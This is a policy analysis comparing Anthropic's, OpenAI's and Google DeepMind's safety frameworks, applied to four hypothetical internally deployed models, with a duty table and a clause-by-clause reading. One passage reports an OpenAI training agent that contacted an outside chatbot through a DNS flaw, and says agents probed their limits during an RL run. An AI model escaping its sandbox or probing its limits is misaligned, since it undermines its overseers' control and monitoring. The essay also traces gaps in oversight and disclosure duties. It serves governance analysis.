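The answers below are based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework is the most likely to change soon, because the company was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

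The four models are invented, and their developer does not plan to release any of them:

1. The training checkpoint is a copy saved halfway through an RL run. Only training and testing systems touch it.
2. The coding agent is the same checkpoint after the company gives it to 300 employees to write code.
3. The research model is finished. Hundreds of copies run AI experiments day and night, and nobody checks their individual steps, but the model could not replace the company's research staff.
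4. The biology model could substantially help a novice build a biological weapon. Fifty employees use it as a chat assistant. It is no better than its predecessors at AI research or at evading oversight.

Each cell in the table gives the strongest duty in the company's framework. "Required if the company so determines" means the duty applies only if the company judges that a condition is met, such as a model reaching a threshold. "Practice only" means the company has described doing something its framework does not require. OpenAI says its monitoring of RL training is required, but it announced the rule in a blog post, so the table lists it as practice only. For the biology model, the safeguards column assumes the company has already discovered the dangerous ability.

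| Model | Company | Must the company test it, and by when? | Must safeguards come first? | Must it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Anthropic | Practice only | Practice only | Not required |
| | OpenAI | Required if the company so determines, at a checkpoint it picks | Required if the company so determines; otherwise practice only | Not required |
| | Google DeepMind | Required if the company so determines; no date | Security against theft: required if the company so determines | Not required |
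| Coding agent | Anthropic | Required if the company so determines, by the next Risk Report | Practice only | Required if the company so determines, within 30 days |
| | OpenAI | Required if the company so determines, before staff use | Required if the company so determines; otherwise practice only | Required if the company so determines; no date |
| | Google DeepMind | Required if the company so determines; no date | Required if the company so determines | Not required |
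| Research model | Anthropic | Required, by the next Risk Report | Practice only | Required, in the next Risk Report |
| | OpenAI | Required if the company so determines, before use | Required if the company so determines; otherwise practice only | Required if the company so determines; no date |
| | Google DeepMind | Required if the company so determines; no date | Required if the company so determines | Not required |
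| Biology model | Anthropic | Practice only | Theft: required. Staff misuse: practice only | Not required |
| | OpenAI | Required if the company so determines, before staff use | Theft: required. Staff misuse: practice only | Required if the company so determines; no date |
| | Google DeepMind | Required if the company so determines; no date | Theft: required. Staff misuse: not required | Not required |

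Only two of the 24 cells on testing and public reporting contain an unconditional duty. Both duties concern Anthropic's research model, and neither has to be met before the model starts work. OpenAI's framework is the only one that requires a test before staff use a model, but OpenAI largely decides which internal models it covers.

### The training checkpoint

Google DeepMind runs its risk process on various checkpoints "as appropriate, throughout the model development process". "As appropriate" could mean that Google adapts the process to each checkpoint, in which case it would have to assess at least some checkpoints before deployment, and a run without any assessment would break the framework. It could also mean that Google decides whether to run the process at all. The framework's stated aim of detecting dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life supports the stricter reading,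 but its detailed rules support the looser one because they name only two moments, the end of a post-training run and the first external deployment. Under either reading, Google does not have to test this particular checkpoint.

The end point of a run is debatable. If Google paused a long RL run for two weeks and then resumed it, Google could treat the pause as the end of one run or as an interruption.

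OpenAI must test "an appropriate checkpoint" only if it forecasts a possible severe risk. This condition has been harder to avoid since Astra reached Critical, because OpenAI could hardly forecast that a stronger successor would pose no such risk. A forecast of possible severe risk would also call for safeguards during development.

How many checkpoints OpenAI must test is harder to settle. Read literally, "an" checkpoint means one per run. But a checkpoint is arguably not "appropriate" if the danger develops after it, so a long run might need several tests. This second reading fits the clause's purpose better, particularly since OpenAI's agents probed their limits more often as one RL run went on. OpenAI could still defend testing only one checkpoint based on the literal wording.

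Anthropic's policy sets no specific duty for a model that the company has not deployed, though two passages could be read to imply one. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions on the basis of risk assessments, and continuing an RL run is arguably such a decision, but the officer chooses which decisions are relevant. Risk Reports cover the company's "models and actions", and training is an action, but the policy then lists only deployed models as within a report's scope. The more natural reading is that neither passage creates a duty, so Anthropic's tests of training snapshots count as practice rather than as a requirement.

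On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only about two and a half hours after that. If the alert had the highest priority, staff overran the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set in August by about two hours. That limit is a company practice, not a rule in the Preparedness Framework, so the delay would not have broken the framework.

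The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would cover this checkpoint too, but it is still only a guideline.

None of the three frameworks requires a public report on the checkpoint. If the checkpoint caused an incident, OpenAI might still disclose it. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and that the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree. This practice would not lead OpenAI to publish a worrying result from an ordinary test.

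### The coding agent

Anthropic's duties begin if it determines that the agent's risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of earlier models. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", and it is unclear whether the risks should be compared before or after safeguards. If after, Anthropic could give staff a much more capable agent under much closer monitoring, conclude that the risk had not grown and report nothing. The words "could pose" favour a comparison before safeguards, but Risk Reports assess the risk that remains after them, which favours the other reading.

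The word "risks" also matters for a half-trained model. Anthropic asks whether a public release is significantly more capable than earlier models, but for internal models it asks about risk. The coding agent might be no more capable than the last public model and still be riskier, because its training to behave well is unfinished. Judging it only by its test scores would then lead to the wrong conclusion that it does not qualify.

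The baseline for the 30-day analysis can also be higher than the Risk Report's, because it includes models that Anthropic has analysed only in system cards. Suppose the agent is slightly riskier than Mythos 5.2, which came out three months after the August report. It might significantly exceed the models in that report, in which case Anthropic would have to cover it by February. But it would not significantly exceed Mythos 5.2, so the 30-day period would not begin.

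OpenAI clearly has to test the agent before staff use it if the agent is "significant" and represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI does not specify whose frontier it means. A half-trained checkpoint may be no better than the best model inside the company, yet far ahead of anything the public can use.

The framework's general rule is wider, but it exempts risks that an existing Safeguards Report addresses. That exemption may have grown since September. OpenAI presumably wrote such a report before releasing Astra at Critical, and it could argue that the report addresses the cyber risks of any similar model. The better view is that the report covers only Astra's release, because a Safeguards Report analyses how harm could occur in a "given deployment". The coding agent can edit OpenAI's source code, which Astra's customers cannot do, so a report on customer use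 would leave out the risk of sabotage.

If the agent has reached High in cybersecurity, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". If each of the 300 users runs four copies at once, 1,200 agents are at work, about as many as used the message board in July, even though 300 people may be a small share of the staff. The number of agents is a better measure of this risk than the number of users, since the concern is what the agents might do. It is also unclear whether the model must have long-range autonomy for the safeguards to apply, which is the question at issue in the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

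OpenAI's practice is stricter than most of these readings would require. The company tests a model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor before the model leaves isolation for staff use, according to 日本時事新聞. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay earlier coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. Staff who use OpenAI's coding tool must generally turn on an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, also lists adversarial audits.

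These measures mostly concern how a model tends to behave, whereas the tests in the Preparedness Framework concern what it is able to do. A model could therefore pass every alignment test and still have reached High capability in cybersecurity without anyone knowing.

For Google, much depends on whether coding is a "high-risk" use, which Google DeepMind defines by the use's "potential to enable severe threat scenarios". An agent that builds web pages is not high-risk if Google classifies it by its assigned work. If Google classifies it by its permissions, it is high-risk once any of the 300 employees can direct it to the company's security code. The word "potential" supports the second reading. Google could avoid the dispute by blocking the agent's access to sensitive code. However Google classifies the agent, the review is compulsory only if Google has found that the model reached the stealth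 TCL or a research CCL.

### The research model

Anthropic's next Risk Report must cover any model the company is deploying internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Suppose staff choose the research questions on Monday and read the results on Friday. This research is fully autonomous if the phrase describes only the work in between, but not if the model must also choose the questions and judge the answers. The first reading is more convincing, and the table uses it. Under the second, the clause would cover almost nothing until a model could replace the research staff, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for that.

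Risk Reports can also omit a model because of timing, since they cover only internal models in use on the coverage date. If Anthropic used the research model from 1 August to 31 December and then retired it, the reports could omit it, because one coverage date is in July and the next may be as late as February. The policy also calls for a review of decisions to deploy internal models between reports, which seems meant for this situation. But that clause refers to "in-scope models", which the policy defines by the coverage date, so a literal reading excludes the retired model even though a reading based on the clause's purpose includes it. The 30-day rule would still apply if Anthropic determined that the model's risks were significantly greater.

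At OpenAI, it is unclear which models count as "deployed". OpenAI described three stages in November, with internal deployment coming after research. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the research stage includes *using* a model in an isolated environment as well as training and testing it. One example is the 10,000 agents that OpenAI assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A research model that stays in isolation might never reach internal deployment, in which case the alignment tests for that stage would not be required.

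The Preparedness Framework is older than this division and covers "significant agents deployed only internally". Hundreds of agents doing useful work without supervision are deployed in the ordinary sense, but under OpenAI's newer usage they are still in research. The ordinary reading is better, because the newer usage would exempt some of the most significant internal agents from a clause written for them. There is a safety argument for the newer usage, since an isolated model has much less access than a coding agent connected to the company's Slack and source code. OpenAI's separate framework for Californian and EU law does not settle whether these agents are covered, because OpenAI applies it to internal models only "in some cases".

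It is also unclear whether OpenAI's public reporting on "major deployments" covers unreleased models. OpenAI says the reporting is meant to make the public aware of frontier capabilities, which is a reason to include an unreleased model that is more capable than any public one. However, the company has linked the practice to releases.

Google DeepMind names automating machine learning research as a high-risk use, so the research model's work clearly qualifies. Google's conditions for acceptable risk all depend on an assessment, and possibly nobody has assessed the model. Even so, the conditions probably allow an unassessed model to start work. A stricter reading would bar Google from deploying the model until someone had assessed it. But the same conditions govern further development, so that reading would also bar Google from training any checkpoint further until it had assessed it, which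 Google can hardly have meant.

If the model researched mathematics instead of AI, Anthropic's clause would still cover it, because "fully autonomous research" is not limited to any field. Google's example would no longer apply, and proving theorems probably has little potential to enable severe harm by itself. Anthropic's wording is broader than the risk requires in this case, but it means the company does not have to predict where the research will lead.

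### The biology model

The companies might disagree on whether this model has reached a threshold, because each defines dangerous help differently. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach either company's threshold even if it helps no more than today's public chatbots. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds but gives no baseline, so a reader could compare the model with no AI or with what anyone can already use.

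The thresholds also differ in the scale of harm they require. Suppose the weapon would probably kill about 200 people. Google might call this significant but not severe and place the model at its biological TCL. The death toll is also below OpenAI's standard for severe harm, but the model might still reach OpenAI's High threshold, which requires only meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic's threshold requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the company generally reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. On a strict reading, the model would not meet that threshold, although the same attack could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

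Once a company finds that the model has reached its threshold, it must protect the weights from theft. The rules on misuse by staff are less clear.

OpenAI lists safeguards against biological misuse only "before external deployment". Its general rule for covered systems at High could extend them to staff use, since an employee with bad intentions could plausibly cause harm. But OpenAI mentions malicious insiders only when it discusses models at Critical, which weakens this reading. It also accepts "trust-based access", meaning evidence that the people with access will not misuse the model, so vetting the fifty employees might be enough. 日本時事新聞 reports that, in practice, OpenAI applies the same biological and cyber filters to staff as to the public.

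Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including filters, for AI systems with this ability. The plan does not exclude internal systems, so it could cover the fifty employees. But the matching recommendation for the industry concerns theft and misuse through "product surfaces". Anthropic mentions malicious employees only in its recommendations for models that automate research, which suggests it was not considering such employees here. Google's text is clearer, because Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders.

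The public would probably not hear about the biology model from any of the three companies. Anthropic's internal triggers leave out biological risk, and OpenAI would disclose the model only if it regarded use by fifty employees as a "major" deployment. Google aims to tell only governments, and only about risks it considers unmitigated from models at a CCL. California's Office of Emergency Services might still learn about the model from the company's confidential summaries under SB 53, if the company had assessed the risk of using it internally.
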